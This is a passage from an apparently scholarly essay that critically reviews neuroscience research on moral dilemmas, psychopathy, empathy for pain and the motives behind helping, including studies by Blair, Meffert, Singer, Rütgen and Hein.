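The behavioural studies that Quinlan and Cohen collect are more damaging. Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of cases, and people switched from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one in only 11%. In a study of more than 1,400 people, neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often people gave utilitarian answers. Slow reasoning therefore doesn't seem necessary for most utilitarian answers.

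Quinlan and Cohen also call the account unfalsifiable, which is hard to reconcile with their list of failed predictions. They make a stronger point when they complain that the account's defenders can always say an experiment failed to trigger the emotional process. They prefer a theory with a single process, in which people compare how much they value each option and have a bias towards or away from acting. This theory would explain the reluctance to push as a bias towards doing nothing, without a separate emotional system.

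### Dilemmas compared with other moral judgments

Most moral judgments do not involve dilemmas. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 papers on dilemmas with 28 on other moral tasks, such as judging a plain case of wrongdoing, to find brain regions where studies reported activity more consistently than chance would predict. Both kinds of task activated a shared set of regions, including the vmPFC. Dilemmas more consistently activated the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of each side of the brain, and an area above the vmPFC in the middle of the frontal lobes. The other tasks more consistently activated parts of the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex.

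Fu and colleagues suggest that people deliberate more over dilemmas and rely more on quick emotional evaluation for other moral judgments. But their comparison used a lenient statistical threshold, and the tasks differed in other ways. Nearly all the dilemma studies asked what "you" would or should do, while most of the others asked about someone else's conduct. All the dilemmas were also unpleasant, whereas many of the other tasks included good deeds. When they compared only tasks with negative content, no region was more consistently active for dilemmas than for the other tasks.

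The meta-analysis could not separate personal from impersonal dilemmas, so it did not test Greene's original comparison. But the main brain areas it found for dilemmas are almost the same ones that Greene linked to emotion in 2001. Fu and colleagues interpret activity there differently, as a sign of handling conflict, thinking about other people's minds and relating events to oneself. If they are right, Greene's students may have been thinking harder about the stranger on the bridge, whether or not the thought upset them.

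## Psychopathy as lack of ability or lack of inclination

In Kahane's study, people who accepted more harm in the dilemmas scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, but they were ordinary volunteers. Clinical psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, manipulation and shallow emotion with impulsive and antisocial conduct. The usual estimate is that about 1% of the population has it, according to the distributor Penguin Random House's page for *Psychopathy Unmasked*, a book critical of the diagnosis.

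Suppose a man with psychopathy takes money from an elderly neighbour while she begs him to stop. If he can't tell that she is frightened, or can't see why her fear should count against taking the money, he lacks an ability. If he understands all this and it doesn't move him, he lacks the inclination. He takes the money in either case, so we can't tell from the theft alone which he lacks.

### Hare's checklist

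Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, describe how it works. An assessor interviews the person about school, family, work and criminal history, then scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. The items include "superficial charm", "callous/lack of empathy" and "poor behavioral control". The maximum total is 40, and the common cut-off for psychopathy is 30.

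A score of 2 on fifteen items is enough to reach the cut-off of 30, so in principle someone could meet it with a score of zero for lack of empathy. Two people with the same diagnosis may therefore differ in the trait that matters for understanding their motives.

The checklist also counts past conduct, including juvenile delinquency and the variety of a person's crimes. If a court asks why a man has committed so many assaults, and an expert replies that he is a psychopath, the answer is partly circular, because the assaults helped raise his score. The score may still predict what he will do next, since past conduct is often a good guide to future conduct, but predicting his conduct does not explain it. Leaving out the criminal items only partly solves this problem, because an assessor also judges callousness largely from how the person has treated others.

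To explain the conduct of people with psychopathy, researchers need to find another way in which they differ from other people and measure it separately from the conduct. Researchers have looked mainly at whether people with psychopathy understand moral wrongs and how their brains respond to other people's pain.

### Moral and conventional wrongs

Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. *Psychopaths and blame* calls wrongs like talking in class authority-dependent and wrongs like hitting authority-independent. Psychologists use this contrast to test whether someone distinguishes moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

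In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave such a test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. They heard short stories about children who broke rules, and Blair asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be acceptable if the teacher permitted it. The comparison group separated the two kinds of wrong, but the psychopathic group largely did not. The psychopathic group also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

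Blair proposed that people learn to treat harm as a special kind of wrong because they find a victim's distress unpleasant. Someone who doesn't respond to distress should therefore see hitting as breaking an ordinary rule, and think it acceptable if a teacher allows it. But the psychopathic offenders tended to make the opposite mistake, saying that even talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

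Blair suggested that the offenders wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, which makes sense for people hoping to be released. If so, the result is hard to interpret. Calling everything wrong is the safest way to look reformed, so an offender who knew the difference might give the same answers as one who didn't.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 imprisoned offenders with varying PCL-R scores a list of acts and told them that exactly half were moral wrongs, meaning that they would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. The offenders had to identify that half, so they could not call everything wrong. Their total PCL-R scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although IQ and some parts of the checklist did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little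 evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

The larger sample makes this the stronger study. With 109 people, it could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2, but it would probably have detected a failure as marked as the one Blair reported. However, the two tests measured slightly different things. Aharoni's team told offenders that there was a distinction and how many acts fell on each side, whereas Blair tested whether offenders would draw the distinction unprompted. An offender might be able to sort the acts when asked and still take no notice of the difference in daily life.

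A psychopath might also sort acts correctly by relying on what other people think. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online experiment in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. If people with more psychopathic traits merely misunderstood society's standards, those traits should have been related to the answers in the same way in both groups. The results suggested that these people differed in both their knowledge of society's standards and their own standards.

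Other studies have found differences in answers to only some kinds of moral question. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered dilemmas in two forms, "Is it acceptable to …?" and "Would you …?". Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would do the harm, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits in community volunteers affected judgments about frightening people, whereas earlier studies with standard dilemmas had often found no effect on judgments about harming people. Neither study tested diagnosed offenders, so the results are only a rough guide to clinical psychopathy.

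### Kumar's argument for an impaired capacity

Philosophers who dispute motivational internalism have used psychopaths as counterexamples, much as Roskies used patients like EVR. In 2016 Victor Kumar objected that both sides assumed their own theory when deciding what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists said that psychopaths make no real moral judgments because they are unmoved, and their opponents said that the judgments are real because psychopaths use moral words competently.

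Kumar proposed a test that favours neither side. He treats moral judgment as a natural kind, a category that psychologists can discover by finding features that regularly occur together, as biologists do with species. On his account, someone who judges an act morally wrong typically treats the wrong as serious, as applying to people in general, and as independent of what any authority says. These are roughly the features that the moral/conventional task measures.

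A person can have some of these features and lack others. Psychopaths know that hitting is wrong and can say so, but in Blair's study they treated it as the same kind of wrong as talking in class. Kumar concluded that their capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. This means they are not clear cases of people making moral judgments, so they are not clear counterexamples to internalism. He did not think this saved internalism, which in his view can't explain why their moral judgment is impaired.

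An intermediate position fits the mixed evidence better than either extreme. But Aharoni's results mean that any impairment is probably milder than Blair's results from ten offenders suggested. "Impaired" is also vague enough to cover almost any result between complete failure and a perfect score. To make Kumar's claim testable, someone would have to specify which features are weak in psychopathy and by how much.

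### Watching hands, with and without an instruction

Even if a psychopathic offender understands that slapping someone is wrong because it hurts, he may not respond to the pain when he sees it. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues tested whether such offenders are unable to respond or merely don't, by showing them the same films with and without an instruction to empathise. The team scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy in Groningen and compared them with 26 other people.

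Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes three stages:

1. Participants watched clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The team asked them to watch as they would watch a favourite film.
2. They watched the clips again, now with an instruction to feel what one of the actors was feeling.
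3. An experimenter did similar things to the participants' own hands, including slapping them, to find the brain regions that were active when they experienced the touch themselves.

During the first viewing, the psychopathic offenders showed less activity than the comparison group in brain regions involved in their own actions, sensations and emotions. When the team asked them to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, described psychopathy as a reduced *propensity* to empathise, "paired with a preserved capacity to empathize when required to do so".

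The third stage strengthens the study because it let the team look for activity in areas that responded to the touch itself, rather than rely on unrelated experiments to interpret the activity. But the instruction always came with the second viewing, so the study can't separate its effect from any effect of seeing the clips again. With only 18 offenders, the team could also have missed a moderate remaining difference. Brain activity is also an indirect sign of feeling. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review that broadly accepts the interpretation, calls it "somewhat speculative" because the findings are purely neural.

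### What responding on request can show

Scheffer and colleagues treat capacity as an upper limit on how much a person can empathise, and motivation as a willingness to enter situations that call for empathy. If someone responds normally when asked to empathise, their capacity must be at least normal, however little they respond the rest of the time. A weak response to the same request is harder to interpret, because the person may be unable to do more or may not be trying. It is therefore easier for researchers to show that someone has the capacity than that they lack it.

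*Rational, emotional, or both?* points to a similar pattern in understanding other minds. People with high psychopathic traits do about as well as others when they are explicitly told to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse when they aren't.

The term "low propensity" describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. The offenders may have paid little attention to the hands, noticed the pain but found it uninteresting, or found empathising more tiring than other people do. A further experiment could ask them, without mentioning feelings, to watch the hands closely, perhaps by counting the slaps. If that alone brought their responses close to normal, inattention would probably be the explanation.

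We also don't know whether the offenders cared about the person in the film while following the instruction to empathise. An actor can vividly imagine a character's grief and leave it behind when the play ends. The offenders may have complied to please the staff, to do well on the test or to pass the time. Their ultimate motive would then be one of these aims, and empathising would be a means to it.

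Someone can also use empathy against the person they empathise with. A con man, for example, needs to know what his target is feeling. Medical Xpress suggests that this combination of low propensity and intact capacity could explain how psychopathic people can be callous towards a victim and yet charming while winning the victim's trust. But according to the release, nobody had shown that psychopathic people switch their empathy on and off to suit a situation.

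To test for concern, the team could have let each offender stop the slaps by giving up something he valued, at a point when the instruction to empathise no longer applied. If he cared about the other person, he should have been more willing to do this when the slaps were harder, even if nobody would find out. Meffert's experiment offered no such choice, so it provides evidence about the capacity to respond to another's pain but not about a motive to relieve it.

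The distinction between ability and inclination also matters for treatment. The University of Groningen (2013) suggested that therapists might try to mobilise the empathy their patients already have instead of creating it, but said more research was needed first. A patient who learned to respond automatically to other people's pain would not necessarily want to prevent it.

### Trying to feel more

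Shane and Groat thought that Meffert's offenders might have understood the other person's pain better intellectually without feeling anything themselves. So they asked 67 people on probation or parole in Albuquerque about their *own* emotions. Fifteen scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, 29 scored from 21 to 29, and 23 scored 20 or less. In the scanner, the participants saw neutral pictures and unpleasant ones, such as snakes, dead bodies and people crying. Before each unpleasant picture, Shane and Groat instructed them to watch naturally, to increase whatever emotion the picture produced, or to decrease it.

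When they just watched, the high scorers showed less activity than the other groups in several regions, including parts of the lower frontal lobes and the left insula. No region was less active in them than in the other groups when they tried to increase their emotion. Their activity then was about the same as the low scorers' activity when just watching. Higher PCL-R scores were still linked to weaker insula activity during just watching after controlling for drug use and IQ.

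One reason for caution about calling this activity emotion is that participants rated how strongly they felt after each picture, and these ratings did not differ clearly between the groups. The high scorers reported about as much emotion as everyone else even when their brains responded less. Either they exaggerated or the brain activity was a poor measure of how much they felt.

The instruction to *decrease* emotion also raised activity across the whole sample, including in the insula on both sides. Some of the rise may therefore have come from the effort of controlling an emotion in either direction. Shane and Groat compared the two instructions directly and found more activity in the left insula when people tried to feel more than when they tried to feel less, so effort probably does not explain the whole rise. But the low scorers did not show this difference in the insula, so it is harder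 to interpret the difference as the normal sign of stronger feeling.

The change of task also left the original question about other people unanswered, because being able to increase one's own disgust at a picture of a corpse doesn't show that one can feel for somebody else. There is some evidence that psychopathic offenders find feeling for others harder. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking*, Jean Decety and colleagues showed 121 prisoners pictures of bodily injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to another person. Prisoners with high PCL-R scores responded typically when they imagined themselves in pain, but when they imagined someone else in pain, both their brain activity and the estimated influence of the insula and amygdala on frontal areas were atypical.

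Here an explicit instruction to consider another person did not produce a normal response, in a sample much larger than Meffert's. Both results could be right, because watching a hand being slapped gives a person more to respond to than imagining a stranger behind a photograph. But it is too early to say that the capacity for empathy is intact.

Decety's team also found that, among the high scorers, those with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits had stronger activity in the ventral striatum while they imagined someone else in pain. That region responds to rewards, but inferring from its activity that they enjoyed the thought would be another weak reverse inference.

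Prisoners with high psychopathy scores may also be worse at working out what others feel, even when the task requires it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* describes a study in which 94 male prisoners looked at pictures of two people, one with the face covered, and had to identify the hidden person's emotion. Those with high levels of psychopathy had difficulty identifying fear, happiness and sadness, but their brain activity was reduced only for fear. The evidence suggests that people with high levels of psychopathy are less inclined to respond to others' feelings and also have some limits on ability, which vary with the task.

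### Is there a psychopathic brain?

If psychopathy were a distinct brain disorder, a scan might explain the conduct without the checklist's circularity. Many of the studies behind this idea are very small. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* lists fMRI experiments with psychopathic groups of 8, 10 and 14 people. Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, reported mixed results and no consensus.

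Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, pooled 460 locations of activity reported in 25 fMRI studies to see where the results agreed. During tasks, psychopathy was associated with more activity in midline regions of the default mode network and in the inner part of the temporal lobes, including the amygdala, and with less activity in part of the dorsal anterior cingulate.

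This was hard to reconcile with the best-known theory, that psychopathic people don't react to distress because their amygdala is underactive. The results of individual studies also conflict. Shane and Groat found no difference in amygdala activity when people simply watched unpleasant pictures. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, psychopathic offenders who watched violent scenes had stronger responses in the insula and the anterior cingulate than healthy people did, the opposite of what we would expect from Meffert's first viewing.

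Pooling methods of this kind use the locations where studies found a difference, so they can show where positive findings cluster, but they give little weight to comparisons that found nothing.

*Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared original studies of brain structure in people assessed with the PCL-R with the reviews that summarised those studies. The reviews cited a significantly smaller proportion of null findings than the studies had reported. Suppose that a study measures 20 regions and finds that one is smaller in psychopaths. By the usual standard of significance, chance alone would produce one such result in 20 on average. A review that mentions only the smaller region turns a mostly negative study into support for a brain abnormality.

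Confident summaries are still common. Scheffer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that smaller vmPFC volume "has been consistently associated with clinical psychopathy". They cite several positive studies, but if Jalava and colleagues are right, establishing consistency also requires knowing how many studies measured the region and found no difference.

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, one of Jalava's co-authors, extends the criticism to the whole diagnosis. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) argues that courts have misused the diagnosis, and describes the book as scientific criticism and "criminal justice activism". In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, an excerpt from the book, Larsen says that brain scans have given the checklist scientific authority, which may strengthen other claims about people with the diagnosis. Because Larsen worked on the 2021 review, the book does not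 independently confirm it.

Defenders of the brain research have some good replies. Jalava's review concerned brain structure, so it does not show that the findings on brain activity are wrong. Bias in the reviews doesn't mean that no differences exist, only that readers have overestimated how reliable those differences are. And studies of brain activity may disagree because they used different tasks and instructions, in which case the inconsistency would be informative. Meffert's results support this last reply, since the same offenders' brain activity was clearly different from other people's in one viewing and nearly normal in the next.

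But that reply also weakens the case for a psychopathic brain. If the difference in activity depends on what the experimenter has just asked for, it is not a fixed defect that a scan could detect. Even a reliable difference would not show whether the man who robs his neighbour lacks an ability or an inclination. The dorsal anterior cingulate is active in pain, conflict and effort, so low activity there could mean that his neighbour's fear doesn't distress him, that he feels no conflict about the theft, or that he isn't trying to understand her.

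## Shared brain responses to pain and the motive to help

Meffert's team looked for empathy in brain regions that were active both when an offender felt a slap and when he watched one. Tania Singer's group had made this approach well known with an experiment on couples, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). The group scanned women whose partners sat next to the scanner. In some trials the woman received a painful electric shock, and in others a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one.

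Both kinds of trial activated the anterior insula on both sides, the front part of the anterior cingulate, the brainstem and the cerebellum. Only the woman's own pain activated the sensorimotor cortex, the back of the insula and a part of the cingulate further back. The shared insula and cingulate responses were stronger in women with higher empathy scores.

Singer's group concluded that the women shared how bad their partners' pain felt, but not its physical sensation. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2013 interview *Feeling Others’ Pain*, Singer said more generally that we use the brain's representations of our own feelings to understand what other people feel. If that is right, my partner's pain is unpleasant for me too, and I may want to end it for that reason alone.

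### What overlapping activity can show

Two experiences can activate the same brain region without having much in common. Each point in an fMRI image covers so many neurons that one group could respond to a person's own pain and a different group to someone else's. Or the same neurons could respond in both cases to something other than pain, such as the importance of what is happening, since a woman who learns that her partner is about to be hurt will find that important too.

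Poldrack's map showed that the anterior insula and anterior cingulate are active in many kinds of study. Parts of the cingulate that respond to pain can be active in people born unable to feel it. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* pooled many imaging studies and found that the left anterior insula and part of the cingulate were also active when people empathised with unpleasant states other than pain, though less consistently.

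Singer's group had an advantage over Iacoboni's because it also measured the same women's responses to their own pain. But concluding from the overlap that the women shared their partners' pain is still a reverse inference.

### Separate patterns for felt and observed pain

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, tested whether a pattern of brain activity that tracks felt pain also tracks observed pain. The 28 volunteers felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot in some trials. In others, they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries were happening to them. They rated the intensity after every trial, and the average ratings for heat and pictures were almost the same.

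For felt pain, the team used the pattern that Wager's group had developed from painful heat. For observed pain, they trained a new pattern and tested it on volunteers whose data they had left out of the training. They checked how often each pattern gave a higher reading for the most intense level than for the least intense, which would happen half the time by chance.

| | Stronger or weaker heat | Worse or milder injury in a picture |
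|---|---|---|
| Pattern for felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Pattern for observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% was clearly different from guessing. But with only 28 volunteers (64% is 18 of them), the pattern for observed pain could still be weakly connected with felt pain.

Krishnan's team also found the usual overlap in the insula and cingulate. Within it, though, points with higher weights in the pattern for felt pain tended to have lower weights in the pattern for observed pain (the correlations were −0.31 in the insula and −0.41 in the cingulate). Weiskopf's warning about classifier maps applies to these correlations, since a point's weight is a poor guide to what it does. The better evidence that the two patterns differ is that neither could predict the other kind of pain.

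A smaller experiment with 15 people gave less clear results. In all 15, the pattern for felt pain responded more to their own electric shocks than to observed pain. The pattern for observed pain responded more to observed pain than to shocks in only 11, which could be due to chance. The team had expected a weaker response in this experiment because participants weren't asked to imagine the injuries as their own.

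Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method was not the most sensitive way to find shared activity, since they trained each pattern on one kind of pain. A procedure trained to predict both kinds might find something in common. Their pictures also showed strangers' limbs, whereas Singer's volunteers knew that someone they loved was being hurt beside them. The results are strong evidence that looking at an injury doesn't reproduce the brain's response to felt pain, but weaker evidence that the two experiences have nothing in common, not even their unpleasantness.

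### Reducing empathy with a fake painkiller

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, agreed that overlap could not settle the question. They proposed reducing people's own pain to see whether their empathy falls too.

A doctor gave volunteers a pill with no active ingredient and described it as an expensive, highly effective painkiller. To make this convincing, the team then gave them moderate shocks but led them to think these were as strong as the strong shocks they had felt earlier. In the scanner, the volunteers received shocks and also saw when another person was supposedly receiving them. They knew the other person had not taken the pill. The final analysis compared 49 people who took the pill with 53 in a control group.

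In a second experiment, 50 people took the fake painkiller. Half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids, and the other half took a second placebo. These are the differences in ratings, in standard deviations:

| | Fake painkiller compared with control | Naltrexone compared with second placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Own pain | 0.79 lower | 0.62 higher |
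| The other person's pain | 0.52 lower | 0.70 higher |
| Own unpleasant feelings while watching | 0.44 lower | 0.63 higher |

The fake painkiller also reduced activity in the insula and cingulate, by 0.46 standard deviations for the volunteers' own shocks and 0.40 for the other person's. The right insula, taken separately, showed no clear reduction for the other person's shocks. The team did not scan anyone in the naltrexone experiment.

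This is better evidence of a connection than overlapping brain responses are, because when the team changed people's own pain, their responses to someone else's pain changed too. But the connection may not be a shared feeling. A volunteer whose own shocks felt mild might have reasoned that the other person's were mild too. That would explain why volunteers rated the other person's pain lower, but it less easily explains why their own feelings were milder while watching.

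The pill may also have dulled unpleasant feelings in general. Rütgen and colleagues note that placebos can affect emotions other than pain. Their comparison of painful and harmless shocks doesn't rule out a general effect, because the harmless shocks were not unpleasant. They also excluded ten people who did not respond to the placebo, but made no equivalent exclusions from the control group, so the people left in the placebo group may have been unusually suggestible.

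The naltrexone result is similarly ambiguous, as Rütgen's team point out. The drug may have acted on empathy directly, or it may have restored the volunteers' own pain, and their empathy then returned for any of the reasons above.

Later results have been mixed. In *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, a placebo reduced people's own pain and slightly reduced their unpleasant feelings about another person's pain, but did not lower their ratings of that pain.

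In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove the influence of expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and told them that both pills improved the scanner's signal. They predicted that blocking the opioid receptors would increase both pain and empathy. Instead, when on naltrexone, people rated their own shocks as less painful (by 0.43 standard deviations) and felt less bad when they watched another person get shocks (by 0.36). Their ratings of the other person's pain did not clearly change. The brain scans were unusable because of a technical fault.

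Braunstein and colleagues take the matching fall as evidence of a shared opioid mechanism, which seems too generous because the mechanism they had in mind would have produced a rise. They argue that naltrexone cannot have dulled all experience, because ratings of the other person's pain did not fall. But a drug that dulled only a person's *own* unpleasant feelings, whatever their cause, would produce the same result. They also say that no independent group has yet replicated the earlier placebo studies from their laboratory.

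*Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) says that researchers once agreed on the idea of shared pain, but that it now faces two challenges. Some researchers think the shared response reflects arousal or negative feeling in general, and others deny that there is any shared representation of pain. The first view fits the evidence better, because it allows for Krishnan's separate patterns and also for the fact that people's own pain and their discomfort at another's pain tend to change together. Watching someone in pain is often unpleasant, probably in part because of processes that also make our own pain unpleasant.

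### Football fans who could take each other's shocks

Even if people share each other's pain, that doesn't explain why they help. Singer distinguishes suffering with someone, which can lead to distress and withdrawal, from compassion, a warm concern that can strongly motivate people to help.

Singer and Batson co-wrote *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences in costly helping* (Hein, Silani and colleagues, 2010). Football fans in a scanner watched a supporter of their own team and a supporter of a rival team receive painful shocks. Big Think reports that the volunteers were 16 men from a Zurich fan club, who could take half of the other man's shock themselves, watch a football video while he received all of it, or watch him receive it. They helped fellow fans more often than rivals, and chose to watch the man suffer in only nine of 144 decisions.

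The best predictor of helping a fellow fan was activity in the anterior insula when the volunteer saw him in pain, together with the concern the volunteer reported. The best predictor of not helping a rival was activity in the nucleus accumbens, together with a low opinion of him. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* describes the surrounding area as typically associated with pleasure, including pleasure at other people's misfortunes. The low opinions make it plausible that some fans enjoyed a rival's pain, but the scans alone are weak evidence of it, as they were for Decety's prisoners.

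Hein and colleagues concluded that insula activity related to empathy "can motivate costly helping". Their evidence was a correlation across 16 people. At that sample size, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so small studies like this tend to overestimate the correlations they report.

A larger study would still not show why people help. Suppose a fan called Reto has a strong insula response when he sees a fellow fan in pain, and then offers to take half the shock. He may be concerned about the man, he may want to relieve his own distress at the sight, or he may be a devoted supporter who thinks fans should stand by one another. If he is devoted, that could lead him to help and also make him pay more attention to the man's pain, which would strengthen the insula response. The response would then predict his offer without causing it.

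On any of these explanations, fans with stronger insula responses would help more, and fans would help their own side more than their rivals.

The football video makes relief from distress a somewhat less likely motive, because it offered an escape like the one Batson gave some of his students. But the video was available for every decision, so the team couldn't compare helping with and without it. Reto might also have expected to keep thinking about the man during the match.

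### Separating care from distress

Ashar and colleagues (2017), in *Empathic Care and Distress*, developed separate fMRI markers for how much care and how much distress people felt when they followed lifelike accounts of others in need. The care marker overlapped with brain regions linked to value, including the vmPFC, while the distress marker overlapped with regions linked to mirroring other people's actions and sensations. The two markers were also related differently to eight other feelings.

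Distinguishing care from distress is an advance on treating every response to suffering as "empathy". But the markers for both predicted donations to charity, so a donation doesn't show which feeling led to it. A marker for care also doesn't show what the person ultimately wanted. Someone who feels tenderly towards a sick child may donate for the child's sake or to avoid feeling guilty.

*Empathic concern drives costly altruism* makes a stronger claim in its title. In that experiment, participants' scores for empathic concern and personal distress were unrelated, which is a good reason to study them separately. However, participants had to watch a video of the other person in the pain that resulted from their decision. Reducing that pain also spared them an unpleasant sight, so helping served both motives.

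### Changing the response and changing the situation

To test whether a response to pain influences helping, researchers can weaken the response. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues tried this in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain* (2022), giving 45 people a fake painkiller and another 45 nothing. In each of 75 trials, participants could rest and let another person supposedly receive six shocks, or squeeze a handle to spare that person one to five of them.

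The placebo group helped less often, but only when a squeeze would spare the other person a single shock. When they did help, they used slightly less force. The groups did not differ in a separate test where they squeezed to win money for themselves, so the pill had probably not made people less willing to make an effort in general.

The two groups' ratings of the other person's pain and of their own discomfort at that pain did not clearly differ, although the team had expected the placebo to reduce helping by reducing empathy. An exploratory analysis of individual differences did suggest that empathy played this role. People who felt less pain themselves also reported less discomfort at the other person's pain, and people who reported less discomfort helped less. Discomfort correlated only weakly with helping (0.22), and ratings of the other person's pain had almost no correlation with helping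 (0.01).

That pattern could mean that people helped to relieve their own discomfort or that they were concerned for the other person, since concern can be uncomfortable too. After each choice, lightning symbols on the screen showed the shocks the other person was supposedly receiving, so helping reduced both the other person's pain and how much of it the participant had to watch.

A stronger placebo effect would not have solved this problem, because a pill that makes another person's pain less upsetting could weaken both concern and the wish for relief. To separate them, researchers need to leave the response as it is and change what helping achieves. With football fans, they could record each man's insula response to a fellow fan's pain and then assign him at random to one of three situations. A fan with a strong response should act differently depending on his motive:

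| Situation | Concern for the man | Relief of own distress | Loyalty to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| He must keep watching unless he helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| He can leave and expects to forget what he saw | Helps | Leaves | Helps |
| He must keep watching unless he helps, but the club receives money if he doesn't | Helps | Helps | Often lets the club have the money |

If insula responses stopped predicting help when fans could leave and forget, relief would be the best explanation. If they stopped predicting help when the club stood to gain from the man's pain, loyalty would be the best explanation. If they still predicted help in every situation, concern would be the most likely of the three. Fans might also help out of duty or to impress the experimenters, which would need separate tests. A loyal fan might think that supporting the club means protecting each of its supporters,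 so the researchers would have to ask about that beforehand.

None of these studies made such a comparison. Hein's group later took a different approach, giving people a particular motive and then scanning them as they made a generous choice.

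## Classifying the motive behind an identical generous act

In 2016 Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and three colleagues tried to identify people's motives from brain scans taken while they gave money away. The paper's title states that the brain's network architecture reveals human motives. In the football study, nobody could tell why a fan had helped. This time Hein's group gave people a reason to be generous beforehand, then tested whether a classifier could identify that reason from the scans.

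### Two reasons to be generous

Each participant met two partners, who were secretly working with the experimenters. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of two procedures, or "inductions". The 18 people in the empathy group repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks. The 16 people in the reciprocity group faced shocks themselves, and one partner repeatedly gave up money to spare them. In both groups, the second partner did nothing notable and served as a baseline. Participants in both groups received the same number of shocks, so their own pain could not explain later differences in their brains.

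In the scanner, participants then divided money between themselves and one partner at a time. In each trial, one option was better for the partner and the other was better for the participant. Both groups chose the generous option more often for the special partner than for the baseline partner, and the increase was about the same in each group. A Bayesian analysis gave an 84% probability that the two inductions had equal effects. An observer could not have told from a generous choice alone which induction had come before it.

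Two correlations gave some evidence that the inductions had worked as planned. In the empathy group, people who felt worse when they saw the shocks gave more later (a correlation of −0.51 between how good they felt and how much they gave). In the reciprocity group, people who felt better after the partner's favour gave more (0.57).

A standard comparison found no brain region where activity differed between the two kinds of generous choice, even at a very lenient threshold. Compared with generosity towards the baseline partner, both kinds involved the left anterior insula, the left ventral striatum and the anterior cingulate.

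### Estimating how regions influence each other

Two regions can have the same average activity in two situations and still differ in how closely changes in one follow changes in the other. Hein's group therefore estimated effective connectivity, meaning how strongly activity in one region influences another according to a model. They used a method called dynamic causal modelling, which works roughly like this:

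1. The researchers choose the regions and draw the possible connections between them. Hein's group allowed four: from the cingulate to the insula, from the insula to the cingulate, and from each of these to the striatum. They also allowed each region to receive an input from outside the network, which made seven quantities to estimate.
2. They write an equation for how activity in each region changes over time. A simplified version for the insula is *change in I = −s × I + a × C + k × u*. Here *I* and *C* are activity in the insula and the cingulate, *s* is how quickly insula activity fades, and *u* is 1 during a generous choice and 0 otherwise. The number *k* is the strength of the outside input, and *a* is the strength of the connection from the cingulate. If *a* is positive, activity in the cingulate raises activity in the insula. If it is negative, it lowers it.
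3. A second set of equations converts this hidden nerve activity into the blood-oxygen signal that a scanner would record.
4. A computer adjusts the unknown numbers until the predicted signal fits the recorded one, while keeping them within a plausible range.

The estimates depend on the diagram drawn in the first step. If a region the researchers left out drives both the cingulate and the insula, its effect may wrongly appear in the model as a connection between the two. Hein's group also left out connections from the striatum back to the cortex, because most of them pass through the thalamus. Nobody stimulated or silenced a region to check whether the estimated influences were real.

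### From connections to a motive

Brodersen, Schofield and colleagues (2011), in *Generative Embedding for Model-Based Classification of fMRI Data*, had shown how to use such estimates for classification. They modelled the connections between regions involved in hearing speech, and a classifier then distinguished patients with aphasia, a language disorder, from healthy people with 98% accuracy.

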